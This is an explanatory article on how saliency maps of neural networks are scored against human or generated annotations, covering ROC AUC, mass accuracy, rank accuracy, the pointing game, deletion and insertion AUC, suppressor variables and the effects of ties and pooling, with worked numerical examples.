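# Scoring saliency maps against annotated important and unimportant regions: ROC AUC and mass-based metrics

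## Saliency maps, annotated regions and how the two are compared

A saliency map assigns each feature of an input a number that estimates how much that feature mattered to a machine-learning model's output. The features are usually pixels in an image, but they can also be words in a sentence, squares on a chessboard or time steps in a recording. Researchers use saliency maps mostly on neural networks, because people can't tell from a trained network's parameters, often millions of them, why it labeled one photograph "cow" and another "sheep". If the map is right, overlaying it on the photograph as a heatmap shows which regions had the most influence.

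It is hard to check whether a saliency map is right. One common approach is to have someone mark the parts of the input that ought to matter, and then measure how well the map agrees with the marks. ROC AUC, for example, is the probability that a randomly chosen important feature has higher saliency than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Mass accuracy is the share of the total saliency that falls in the important region.

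### How methods produce a map

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define a saliency method generally as one that takes a model and an input with *d* features and returns *d* importance scores. They point out that with *d* unknowns and only one prediction to explain, infinitely many sets of scores fit, and "importance" has no rigorous mathematical definition that would single out the correct set. Developers of saliency methods narrow the choice by imposing conditions such as completeness, which in its simplest form requires the scores to add up to the model's output.

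Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel in a single backward pass and used its absolute value as the saliency. They reasoned that in a linear model, where the class score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight is that pixel's importance, and that a deep network behaves approximately like such a sum close to any one image, with the derivatives as weights.

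Perturbation methods alter the input and record how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes a simple version in which a grey square moves across a photograph of a dog. The probability of "Pomeranian" drops significantly when the square covers the dog's face. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses many random masks instead, and defines a pixel's saliency as the model's average score over the masks that leave that pixel visible.

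Class-activation methods compute the map from a layer inside the network. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer, whose channels are coarse grids showing where in the image a visual pattern occurs. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that channel's weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. For VGG, a widely used image network, the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which is then enlarged to the size of the image.

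The resulting maps differ a good deal. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes raw gradient maps as noisy at the pixel level, and the layer that Grad-CAM uses as lower in resolution but more informative about the class. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed 25 papers on saliency methods, notes that different methods can give different explanations for the same model and input.

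### A plausible map can be wrong

A saliency map can look convincing yet carry almost no information about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a trained model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output.

The same researchers then replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random ones, step by step from the output layer downwards, and recomputed the maps at each step. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change, however much of the network was random. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank baseline to the real input, the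 outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomization, but the signs of the saliency values lost their original pattern almost at once. Anyone judging by eye could have mistaken these maps for explanations of a working classifier.

Viewers may also misjudge a saliency map because the model does not work the way they expect. Petsiuk and colleagues mention a classifier that detects cows from the grass around them. A viewer would accept a map that highlights the cow, although it is wrong for this classifier, and would blame the saliency method for a map that correctly highlights the grass. Computing a score against a hand-marked cow has the same problem, because the marking is based on the same expectation.

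Researchers have not agreed on one way to test saliency maps. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of unified evaluation metrics among the challenges that earlier surveys agree on.

### Scores, masks and regions

The features are numbered from 1 to *n*, and *s*(*i*) is the saliency of feature *i*. A mask encodes the annotation by labeling each feature as important or unimportant. *I* is the set of important features, and *U* is the set of unimportant ones. Annotators may put features they are unsure about in a third group, which is excluded from the calculation, so the score depends only on the features in *I* and *U*.

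Pixels near the edge of an object fit naturally in the third group, because outlines are imprecise and a coarse map spreads saliency across them. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) instead widens the important region by a margin of 15 pixels. One method in its comparison produced maps only 7 pixels across in the shorter dimension, and without the margin this low resolution would have reduced its score.

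Colour images have three values per pixel, so many saliency methods return three saliency values per pixel, which the evaluator has to reduce to one before scoring the map. This step is called pooling. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three absolute values. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, found no consensus in the literature on how to pool and tried ten ways. The choice affects results. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* reports that gradient maps do worse with the mean over the colour channels than with the maximum.

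Scores also depend on how negative values are handled. In many methods, a negative value means that the feature counted against the output. Taking absolute values makes a strongly negative feature count as important, ranking the raw values puts it at the very bottom, and Grad-CAM's last step sets negative totals to zero. A score therefore applies to a saliency method together with its pooling and sign conventions, and two evaluations of "the gradient method" may have tested different maps.

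### An example with ten features

Suppose that an input has ten features and that an annotator marks three of them as important. The important features have saliency 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The seven unimportant ones have 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. Sorted from most to least salient, they look like this:

| Feature *i* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
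| Saliency *s*(*i*) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Region | *I* | *I* | *U* | *U* | *I* | *U* | *U* | *U* | *U* | *U* |

The map is decent but imperfect. Features 3 and 4 are unimportant and still have more saliency than feature 5, which is important.

The simplest score is the pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* introduced for photographs containing several objects. The evaluator names an object, finds the most salient point in the map for that object, and counts a hit if the point lies on the object and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the proportion of results over a set of images that are hits. In the example, feature 1 is the most salient, with a saliency of 0.9, and it belongs to *I*, so the map scores a hit.

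The pointing game ignores nine of the ten features, so shuffling their values among themselves still gives a hit. The paper that introduced the game treats this as convenient, because a map can do well without covering the whole object. Selvaraju and colleagues objected that the game measures only precision, and changed the procedure to measure recall as well.

Rank accuracy, which Arras and colleagues proposed, uses more of the map. Let *K* be the number of important features. Take the *K* most salient features and compute the share of them that lie in the important region:

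rank accuracy = (number of the top *K* features that are in *I*) / *K*

Here *K* is 3. The three most salient features are 1, 2 and 3, with saliency 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Only features 1 and 2 are in *I*, so the rank accuracy is 2/3.

Arras and colleagues wanted a score less strict than the overlap measures common in object localization, which convert the map into a binary region and favour maps that cover the whole object. Rank accuracy doesn't require this conversion, but it reaches 1 only if every important feature ranks above every unimportant one. If the model relies on one part of a marked object, an accurate map can score below 1 because the rest of the object has no more saliency than the background.

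Rank accuracy also ignores everything below the cut at *K*. Feature 5 lowers the example map's score by a third, and would do the same if its saliency were 0 instead of 0.2. The cut here falls between 0.5 and 0.3, so the order is clear, but in a map with large areas of zero saliency it may fall among equal values, and the result then depends on how the software breaks the tie.

### Other tests, and two meanings of AUC

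Researchers also test saliency maps without annotations. In a perturbation test, the evaluator removes the most salient features from the input and measures how far the model's output falls. In a weight-randomization test, such as the one by Adebayo and colleagues, the evaluator randomizes the model's weights and checks that the map changes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports such a test on an image classifier. Arras and colleagues regard weight randomization as an auxiliary check because it does not directly assess explanations of individual predictions.

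The results of perturbation tests are also called "AUC", which has caused confusion. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two best-known tests, deletion and insertion. In deletion, the evaluator blanks out the image piece by piece, starting with the most salient part, and after each step records the probability that the model assigns to the class it originally predicted. The deletion AUC is the area under the curve of that probability against the fraction of the image removed. A good map makes the curve drop early, so a low value is better. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the most salient parts first, and a high value is better. Petsiuk and colleagues preferred a blurred starting image to a plain one because pixels restored to a plain canvas can introduce spurious evidence. For example, if the restored patch is oval, the classifier may label it a balloon.

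ROC AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of important features with saliency above a threshold against the share of unimportant features above it, as the threshold falls. Higher values are better. The metric requires a mask marking the important features, but it doesn't use the model once the saliency map exists.

Confusing deletion AUC with ROC AUC can reverse a conclusion. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) reports a deletion AUC of 0.0286 for Grad-CAM on a network that classifies bird photographs, where lower is better. A ROC AUC of 0.0286 would mean that the unimportant features almost always outranked the important ones.

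Both kinds of AUC depend only on the order of the saliency values. When Gomez and colleagues rescaled a map from diffuse to sharply focused, its deletion and insertion scores stayed the same because the order of the pixels had not changed.

Gomez and colleagues also criticize deletion and insertion for feeding the model images unlike any in its training data. After they masked 40 per cent of a photograph, the network's internal representation of it was already far from those of ordinary test photographs, so the drop in the output may partly reflect how unusual the image is. Comparing the saliency map with a mask of the important region avoids this problem because it changes neither the input nor the model. Arras and colleagues prefer this method partly for that reason, though it requires someone to supply the mask.

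### Saliency in eye-tracking research

Research on eye movements also uses ROC AUC to score saliency maps, but in that field a saliency map is a prediction of where people will look in an image, and the "important" locations are the points where their gaze rested. The MIT300 dataset, for instance, contains the eye movements of 39 observers per image for 300 photographs, each viewed for two seconds.

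Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, call AUC the most widely used metric for such maps. They say one can think of it as a forced choice between two locations in the image, where the map has to assign the higher value to the one somebody looked at.

The scores are calculated the same way for explanations of neural networks, but a high score means something different. In eye-tracking research, the map is supposed to predict the gaze points, so agreement with them is success. A map that explains a model is supposed to describe the model, but the mask often comes from a person who outlined an object without knowing what the model used. The significance of agreement therefore depends on how the annotator decided what to mark.

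## What "important" can mean in an annotation

Someone who marks part of an input as important may mean that people consider it relevant, that it determines the correct label, or that a particular model's output depends on it. These often coincide, but only the third describes the model. If the mask records one of the first two, a saliency map may differ from it because of the model rather than the saliency method.

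### Relevant to people, to the label or to the model

A radiologist who outlines the tissue that looks cancerous on a mammogram records a human judgment, as does a chess expert who marks the pieces that matter to a move. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, warn that such judgments can be wrong in both directions. For example, a model may use a statistical pattern that experts don't know about, and they would then reject a correct explanation.

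In other datasets the marked features determine the label. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) took sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote each one in a female, a male and a non-binary version. "She loves to spend time with her favorite cat" became "He loves to spend time with his favorite cat", and the model had to identify the version. Only the edited words differ between versions, so the mask follows from the edits, without anyone's judgment. The masks in CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of questions about computer-drawn scenes, are also of this kind.

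Whether a model's output depends on a feature is easiest to define for a linear model. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) counts a feature as influential in such a model if its weight isn't zero, but doesn't attempt an exact definition for more complex models. Other researchers avoid the difficulty by planting a feature in the data or building a model by hand, so that they know what the model relies on.

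### A classifier that recognizes cows by the grass

If the classifier that detects cows from the grass ignores the animal completely, the three meanings don't all apply to the same region. People consider the cow relevant, and the cow determines the correct label, since a photograph of a cow on a beach is still a photograph of a cow. But the model's output depends on the grass, so scoring against an outline of the cow ranks a map that highlights the cow above one that correctly highlights the grass.

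Boggust and colleagues conclude that evaluators should compare maps with human-defined regions only when they know that the model relies on those regions. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, add that cases where saliency falls outside the annotated box may be the most insightful, because they can reveal that a classifier uses the background. They still consider the pointing game worth running, and they take the good performance of existing saliency methods on it as a sign that classifiers base their decisions largely on the objects themselves. That inference assumes that the maps don't highlight objects for some other reason, as the output of an edge detector would.

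A feature can be associated with a label without determining it. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so grass helps to predict the label "cow" but doesn't make it correct. Wilming and colleagues define important features as those with a statistical dependence on the label. By that definition, the grass is important, and so is a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class. If the mask included everything associated with the label, a saliency map that accurately showed a classifier's reliance on grass would score well.

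A model can be accurate without using the features that determine the label. *GECOBench* adapted BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, to its task in several ways. When all gendered words in a sentence could be edited, every adapted version classified at least 98.7 per cent of the test sentences correctly. A small network trained only on the edited sentences had similar accuracy, but its saliency maps generally had higher mass accuracy than BERT's. *GECOBench* attributes BERT's lower scores partly to gender stereotypes from pretraining, which can make the model respond to words unrelated to the label in this dataset. If this is right, some of the saliency on unmarked words was correct. Mass accuracy alone can't confirm it, because the score falls both when a map misrepresents the model and when the model really uses unmarked words.

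### When either of two regions is enough

Even a mask that correctly shows what determines the label may cover more than the model uses. Boggust and colleagues note that a classifier may be able to identify an object from any of several separate parts. Sagemüller and Verdier encountered this when they gradually faded images out and searched for the parts that preserved the classification longest. In many images, the choice of which features to keep was almost arbitrary because any of them was enough.

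Suppose a cow's head and body are each sufficient to identify it, and a model uses only the head. An accurate map leaves the body blank even though the mask includes it. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) discuss this problem in *XAI-TRIS*, for their benchmark of small images containing T-shaped and L-shaped figures. They generated the images themselves and derived the masks from that process. They note that a model may use only a subset of the marked pixels, and that this "must be considered equally correct". They therefore try not to penalize marked pixels with little saliency (omissions) and concentrate on unmarked pixels with high saliency (false positives).

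This is one reason *GECOBench* uses mass accuracy, which reaches 1 whenever all the saliency lies inside the marked region, even if it is spread unevenly. In its example, the first two of four words are marked. A map with saliency 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.1 has a mass accuracy of 0.9, even though the second marked word has no saliency.

Unlike mass accuracy, ROC AUC penalizes a map for correctly giving zero saliency to a feature that is marked as important but that the model ignores. In the earlier example with ten features, suppose that the model uses only features 1 and 2, and that a map gives positive saliency to those two and zero to the rest. Its mass accuracy is 1. Features 1 and 2 each outrank all seven unimportant features, but feature 5, which is also marked as important, ties with all seven. With ties counting one half, the ROC AUC is 17.5/21, or about 0.83.

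Ignoring omissions also has a drawback. If the map shows only the head, mass accuracy is 1 whether the model ignored the body or used it and the saliency method missed it.

Redundancy also complicates the idea of a model's output depending on a region. A model may respond to either the head or the body, so blanking out both changes the prediction but blanking out only one does not. Testing one region at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

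### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is a feature that carries no information about the label by itself but improves predictions in combination with another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a simple case with two features. The label *y* is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The first feature is the label plus some noise *η*, and the second is the noise alone:

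*x*₁ = *y* + *η*

*x*₂ = *η*

Suppose that *x*₁ is 2. The label could be 1 with noise of 1, or −1 with noise of 3, so *x*₁ doesn't settle the matter. The second feature says nothing about the label by itself, because the noise has the same distribution for both labels. But if *x*₁ is 2 and *x*₂ is 1, the label must be 1, and if *x*₁ is 2 and *x*₂ is 3, it must be −1. A linear model with weights 1 and −1 gets every case right:

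*x*₁ − *x*₂ = (*y* + *η*) − *η* = *y*

The weight on the suppressor can be larger than the weight on the informative feature. If the second feature contains a third of the noise, so that *x*₂ = *η*/3, the model's weights must be 1 and −3. The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so a map of absolute gradients gives the suppressor three times as much saliency as the feature that contains the label. If the mask marks only *x*₁ as important, this map has a ROC AUC of 0 and a mass accuracy of 0.25, even though its values are exactly the magnitudes of the model's weights.

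Wilming and colleagues show that the best possible linear classifier gives the second feature a non-zero weight whenever the noise in the two features is correlated, even if it isn't identical.

Suppressors are plausible in real data. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model can diagnose the disease better if it subtracts the level expected at the patient's age. In photographs, a patch of background may help a model correct for the lighting on an object.

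Many saliency methods highlight suppressors. For the two-feature problem, Wilming and colleagues showed mathematically that gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor non-zero saliency when the noise is correlated. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs near one input, and SHAP divides the output among the features by a rule from game theory. A perturbation test would not expose the suppressor's saliency as a mistake, because removing the suppressor makes the predictions worse.

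A few methods gave *x*₂ exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, measures how each feature varies with the model's output across the training data. In the example, the output equals the label, which is unrelated to *x*₂, so the result is zero. Unlike a gradient, Pattern requires the data as well as the model.

### The linear suppressor benchmark

In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues turned the two-feature problem into images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each image is the sum of three components. The signal depends on the label and occupies blobs in the upper left and lower left. The distractor varies independently of the label and occupies blobs in the upper left and upper right. Correlated random noise covers the whole image. Pixels that contain signal count as important, and all others count as unimportant. A model can use the distractor in the upper right to clean up the upper left, where signal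 and distractor overlap.

They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images for each of five signal strengths, trained linear classifiers on them, and scored the absolute values of the saliency maps with ROC AUC. Their other score, PREC90, sets a threshold that at least 90 per cent of the unimportant pixels fall below and measures the share of pixels above it that are important. Marked pixels with low saliency don't count against a map, for the same reason as in *XAI-TRIS*.

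With no signal, every method scored around 0.5, the chance level for ROC AUC. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, and Pattern and three related methods approached a perfect ROC AUC. LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values leveled off at about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, did moderately well. Some methods gave more saliency to the upper right corner, which contains no signal, than to the lower left, which contains only signal and noise.

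These results show that the low-scoring methods highlight pixels unrelated to the label, but not that they misrepresent the classifiers, which could benefit from using the distractor. The winning methods also had an advantage because they measure much the same thing that defines the mask. The benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is related to the label, and Pattern uses the pixel's covariance with the model's output, which closely follows the label when the model is accurate. Wilming and colleagues observed that the best methods' maps for a single image barely resembled that image, and suggested that statistics of the whole training set dominated the maps.

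### Suppressors in XAI-TRIS

Clark and colleagues extended the test to problems that a linear model can't solve. Their images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain a T, an L or both. In the linear problem, a T near the upper left means one class and an L near the lower right means the other. The second problem multiplies the shape with the background instead of adding them. In the third, the shape can appear anywhere and in four orientations. In the last, called XOR, every image contains both shapes, each either lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two shapes differ from the background in the same direction.

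The backgrounds were independent random pixels, smoothed random pixels or photographs. Smoothing makes neighboring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape contains information about the noise inside the shape and can act as a suppressor. The researchers applied 16 saliency methods to three types of model. For comparison, they scored random maps, the image itself and two edge detectors.

In most cases the maps scored lower on smoothed backgrounds than on independent noise. The drop in mass accuracy was clearest for the problem with moving shapes. Suppressors are a likely cause, but the researchers also adjusted the strength of the shapes for each background so that the models would reach at least 80 per cent accuracy. In the moving-shapes problem, the shape made up 0.575 of the mixture on independent noise but only 0.375 on smoothed noise, so part of the drop may come from fainter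 shapes.

On smoothed backgrounds, an edge detector that never used the model beat nearly all the saliency methods on the XOR problem and the moving-shapes problem. No method was best overall. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two extensions of Pattern to neural networks, did well on the linear problem and best on XOR, but lost much of their advantage when the shapes moved.

### Whether a suppressor is important

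The argument for calling a suppressor unimportant starts from how people read saliency maps. Wilming and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A model that corrects for sex diagnoses the disease more accurately. A clinician who sees sex highlighted may conclude that it is a risk factor, and one who knows that it isn't may distrust a good model. Haufe and colleagues argue that people want saliency maps so they can check models against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries or find out what to change in the world. They argue that highlighting a feature unrelated to the label misleads people in each case.

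They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all. In the two-feature example, more noise raises *x*₁ and *x*₂ equally, so the output stays the same. The output changes only if *x*₂ moves while *x*₁ stays fixed, and some of those changes produce impossible inputs. For instance, if both features are 2, the output is 0, which isn't a label.

But other changes produce ordinary inputs. The inputs (2, 1) and (2, 3) both occur in the data and differ only in *x*₂, and the model correctly gives them opposite labels. Integrated gradients was designed to satisfy an axiom called sensitivity, which requires a feature to receive non-zero saliency if an input and a baseline differ only in that feature and get different predictions. A map that gives *x*₂ zero saliency leaves out the only difference between the two inputs.

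The XOR problem is also awkward for the view that a feature matters only if it is related to the label by itself. Each shape is lighter or darker equally often in both classes, so no single pixel of either shape is related to the label except in combination with others. Clark and colleagues say that their XOR mask matches the definition from the linear benchmark, but if that definition considers each pixel separately, it makes every pixel in the image unimportant. Considering combinations of features makes the shapes important, but it also makes suppressors important, since *x*₂ helps to determine the label in combination with *x*₁. Keeping the shapes and excluding the suppressors requires an appeal to how the data arose: the label caused the shapes to be there, but not the background. That distinction is reasonable, but it concerns the data, and the model may make equally good use of the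 shapes and the background.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Haufe and colleagues accept that a correct explanation can be defined in several ways. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, including suppressors, while a physician may want to know which features are biologically relevant. Marking a suppressor as unimportant is right when the goal is to find which features are related to the label, but it seems wrong when the goal is to check whether a map describes the model, because the most accurate maps then lose points.

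### Features that nobody marked

Most annotators mark only what is important, and the evaluator treats everything else as unimportant. But a feature may be unmarked because the annotator had reason to think it irrelevant, because they overlooked it, or because nobody asked about it. Only the first reason justifies putting it in *U*.

Clark and colleagues had to correct for this in their own benchmark. Each image in the linear problem contains either the T or the L, and they marked both locations as important in every image. In an image with an L, the empty space where the T would be is just as informative as the L, so a model could solve the problem by looking only at the upper left corner. A mask covering only the shape that is present would treat that corner as unimportant.

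The case for calling unmarked words unimportant is stronger in *GECOBench*, because these words are the same in all three versions of a sentence and so can't be used to tell which version it is. That makes them irrelevant to the label, but BERT may still use them.

One remedy is to put a feature in *I* or *U* only if there is evidence that it belongs there, and to put all other features in the third, ignored group. For the cow classifier, the grass would go into the ignored group unless someone had checked whether the model uses it. A background feature that is mainly noise but contains a trace of the signal would also go there, since Wilming and colleagues say it isn't clear what importance such a feature should have.

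The third group can change a score considerably. In the ten-feature example, the unmarked features 3 and 4 outrank feature 5. If both are in *U*, the ROC AUC is 19/21, or about 0.90. If the annotator is sure only that features 6 to 10 are unimportant, features 3 and 4 are left out of *U*, every important feature outranks every unimportant one, and the ROC AUC is 1. Mass accuracy rises from 0.63 to 0.89 if the total also excludes features 3 and 4, but stays at 0.63 if the total covers the whole input.

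The map is the same in both cases, but the higher score is computed from fewer comparisons. A saliency method can also put any amount of saliency on ignored features without changing its ROC AUC. If the annotator sets aside all the doubtful features, the remaining ones may be so easy to rank that most methods score well. An evaluator who uses a third group of ignored features should therefore report how many features it contains and how much of the saliency falls on them.

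## ROC AUC as a test of ranking

An evaluator can calculate the ROC AUC of 19/21 for the ten-feature example by drawing the ROC curve and measuring the area under it, or by comparing every important feature with every unimportant one and finding the fraction of pairs in which the important one has more saliency. Both methods always give the same number. The metric is named after the curve, but comparing pairs makes it easier to see what changes the score.

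### Drawing the curve

ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from the early days of radar, when operators had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. To draw the curve for a saliency map, the evaluator chooses a threshold and flags every feature whose saliency is at least that high. Two rates describe the result:

true positive rate = (flagged features in *I*) / (all features in *I*)

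false positive rate = (flagged features in *U*) / (all features in *U*)

In the example, a threshold above 0.9 flags nothing, so both rates are 0. Lowering the threshold to each saliency value in turn gives these results:

| Threshold | Flagged in *I* | Flagged in *U* | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/7 |
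| 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/7 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2/7 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4/7 |
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. Here it climbs to 2/3 before it moves right at all, because the two most salient features are both important. It runs right to 2/7 as the threshold passes features 3 and 4, climbs to 1 at feature 5, and then runs right to the end. The area under it consists of two rectangles:

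2/7 × 2/3 + 5/7 × 1 = 4/21 + 15/21 = 19/21 ≈ 0.905

If every important feature ranks above every unimportant one, the curve rises straight to 1 and the area is 1. If the map carries no information about importance, both kinds of feature pass the threshold at about the same rate, so the curve stays near the diagonal and the area is about 0.5. An area well below 0.5 means that the map tends to rank unimportant features higher, which often indicates a sign error.

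### Why the area is a share of pairs

The example has seven unimportant features, so the curve moves right by 1/7 each time the threshold passes one of them. The curve's height at that step is the share of important features that have more saliency than the unimportant one. Feature 3, for instance, adds a strip 1/7 wide and 2/3 high, because important features 1 and 2 outrank it and important feature 5 doesn't. The strip's area is 2/21, or two of the 21 pairs. Adding up the strips for all seven unimportant features counts every correctly ordered pair once.

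Counting the pairs directly is quicker. Features 1 and 2 each outrank all seven unimportant features, and feature 5 outranks five of them, which makes 7 + 7 + 5 = 19 correctly ordered pairs out of 3 × 7 = 21. The general formula, with ties included, is:

ROC AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (features in *I* × features in *U*)

Each misordered pair in the example lowers the ROC AUC by 1/21, regardless of where the two features rank or how much their saliency differs.

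### Ties

When an important and an unimportant feature have the same saliency, the threshold passes both at once and the curve moves diagonally. A tie counts as one half because the area under this diagonal step is halfway between its value if the important feature came first and its value if the unimportant one did.

If feature 5 has saliency 0.1 instead of 0.2, it ties with two unimportant features and outranks three. It then contributes 3 + 2 × ½ = 4 pairs instead of 5, so the ROC AUC falls to 18/21, or 0.857. If its saliency is 0, it ties with three unimportant features and outranks none, and the ROC AUC falls to 15.5/21, or 0.738. Rank accuracy stays at 2/3 in both cases.

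Ties are common. Setting negative values to zero, enlarging a coarse map by repeating each cell, and storing a map as an image file with 256 brightness levels can all produce them. In *Revisiting Saliency Metrics*, a paper on predicting where people look, Jia and Bruce (2020) point out that calculating AUC requires enough unique values in the saliency map. If a map has only two values, the ROC curve has a single bend and the score gives little information about ranking within the region.

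### Changes that leave the score the same

The ROC AUC stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the saliency values and neither creates nor breaks ties, because every pairwise comparison gives the same result. Squaring the values in the example turns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 into 0.81, 0.36 and 0.04, and 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.25 and 0.09. Feature 5 still ranks below features 3 and 4 and above the other five. Multiplying all the values by 100, adding a constant or dividing by the largest value also has no effect.

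ROC AUC depends only on the ranking of saliency values, which is convenient for comparing methods because their values often have different units. One method may return probabilities and another gradients of an unbounded score. If the metric depended on the size of the values, the evaluator would have to choose a scale for each method, and that choice could determine which method scored best.

A map can have a perfect ROC AUC and still be useless to look at. If every important feature has saliency 0.501 and every unimportant one has 0.500, the ROC AUC is 1, although the heatmap would look like a uniform patch of colour. A map with values of 1 and 0 gets the same ROC AUC, but mass accuracy distinguishes the two maps.

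Taking absolute values, by contrast, can change the order and therefore the score.

### One input at a time or all together

Benchmarks usually contain many inputs, so evaluators have to decide how to get a single score. They can calculate a ROC AUC for each input and average the results, or pool the features of all the inputs and calculate one ROC AUC.

The per-image and combined scores can differ even when every map ranks the features in its own image perfectly. Suppose image A has an important feature with saliency 0.3 and an unimportant one with 0.1, and image B has an important feature with 0.9 and an unimportant one with 0.5. Each image scores 1. The combined list has four pairs of an important and an unimportant feature, and one is in the wrong order because the important feature in A (0.3) has less saliency than the unimportant one in B (0.5). The combined score is therefore 0.75.

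Combining the features of several images into one list can also make bad maps look better. Suppose one image has three important features with saliencies 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and one unimportant feature with saliency 1. A second image has one important feature with saliency 0.1 and three unimportant features with saliencies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Each image scores 0 because every unimportant feature ranks above every important one. But in the combined list, the three important features of the first image rank above the three unimportant features of the second, so nine of the 16 pairs are correct and the score is 0.56.

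With more inputs, most pairs in the combined list soon come from different inputs. If 100 images all have the same numbers of important and unimportant features, only 1 per cent of the pairs come from the same image. The combined score then mainly measures whether saliency values are comparable across images, and many methods aren't meant to make them comparable. Under completeness, for example, the scores for each input add up to the model's output, so a confident prediction gets larger values than a doubtful one.

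Dividing each map by its largest value before combining them partly solves the problem. Image A's values become 1 and 0.33, image B's become 1 and 0.56, and the combined score is 1. This rescaling does not change either image's individual score, but it changes the combined score because it divides the two maps by different numbers.

Averaging the ROC AUCs of individual inputs is the better default, because people usually look at one saliency map at a time. But it gives an input with two marked features as much weight as one with 2,000, and it can't include inputs that lack either important or unimportant features. Computing a single ROC AUC from the combined features of all inputs makes sense if someone plans to apply the same threshold to every map, for instance to flag every region with saliency above 0.5.

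### Maps that cover only part of the region

Suppose a map gives saliency 1 to feature 1 and 0 to the other nine. The only feature it highlights is important, but its ROC AUC is a low 0.667. Feature 1 outranks all seven unimportant features, while features 2 and 5 tie with all seven, so the score is (7 + 3.5 + 3.5)/21 = 14/21.

More generally, if a map gives positive saliency to a fraction *f* of the important features and zero to everything else, its ROC AUC is (1 + *f*)/2. A map that highlights a tenth of the important region therefore scores only 0.55, even though it highlights nothing outside that region. This low score is misleading if the model ignores the rest of the region, like the classifier that uses only the cow's head.

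Tiny amounts of saliency can remove the penalty. If features 2 and 5 have saliency 0.001 instead of 0, they outrank the unimportant features, and the score rises from 0.667 to 1. If the unimportant features have saliency 0.001 instead, and features 2 and 5 stay at 0, the score falls to 0.333. Neither change would be visible in a heatmap. A method that assigns a little saliency to the whole object can therefore score higher than one that assigns exact zeros to parts of it.

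Marking distinguishing features separately from the rest of the object can reduce the problem. Tjoa and Guan, in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, generated pictures of simple cells in which one class may differ from another only by a bar across the middle. Their mask gives the bar a value of 0.9, the rest of the cell 0.4 and the background 0. ROC AUC requires two groups, so an evaluator has to decide whether the rest of the cell counts as important. If it does, a map that highlights only the bar gets a low score. If it doesn't, the same map can score 1, but a map that highlights the whole cell evenly loses points.

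### Easy unimportant features

Many inputs contain large areas that almost any saliency method leaves blank. These areas add pairs that are easy to order, which raises the score.

Suppose we add 90 unimportant features, all with saliency 0, to the ten-feature input. The original ten values stay the same, so features 3 and 4 still outrank feature 5. There are now 3 × 97 = 291 pairs, of which 289 are in the right order. The ROC AUC rises from 0.905 to 0.993 because the same two misordered pairs are now a smaller share of the total.

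A map can get a high ROC AUC without ranking the original ten features correctly. Suppose it gives them random positive values and gives the 90 new blank features 0. Each important feature outranks the 90 blank features and, on average, half of the other seven unimportant ones. The expected ROC AUC is (90 + 3.5)/97, or 0.964, although the map only separates the original features from the blank ones and contains no information about which of the ten matter.

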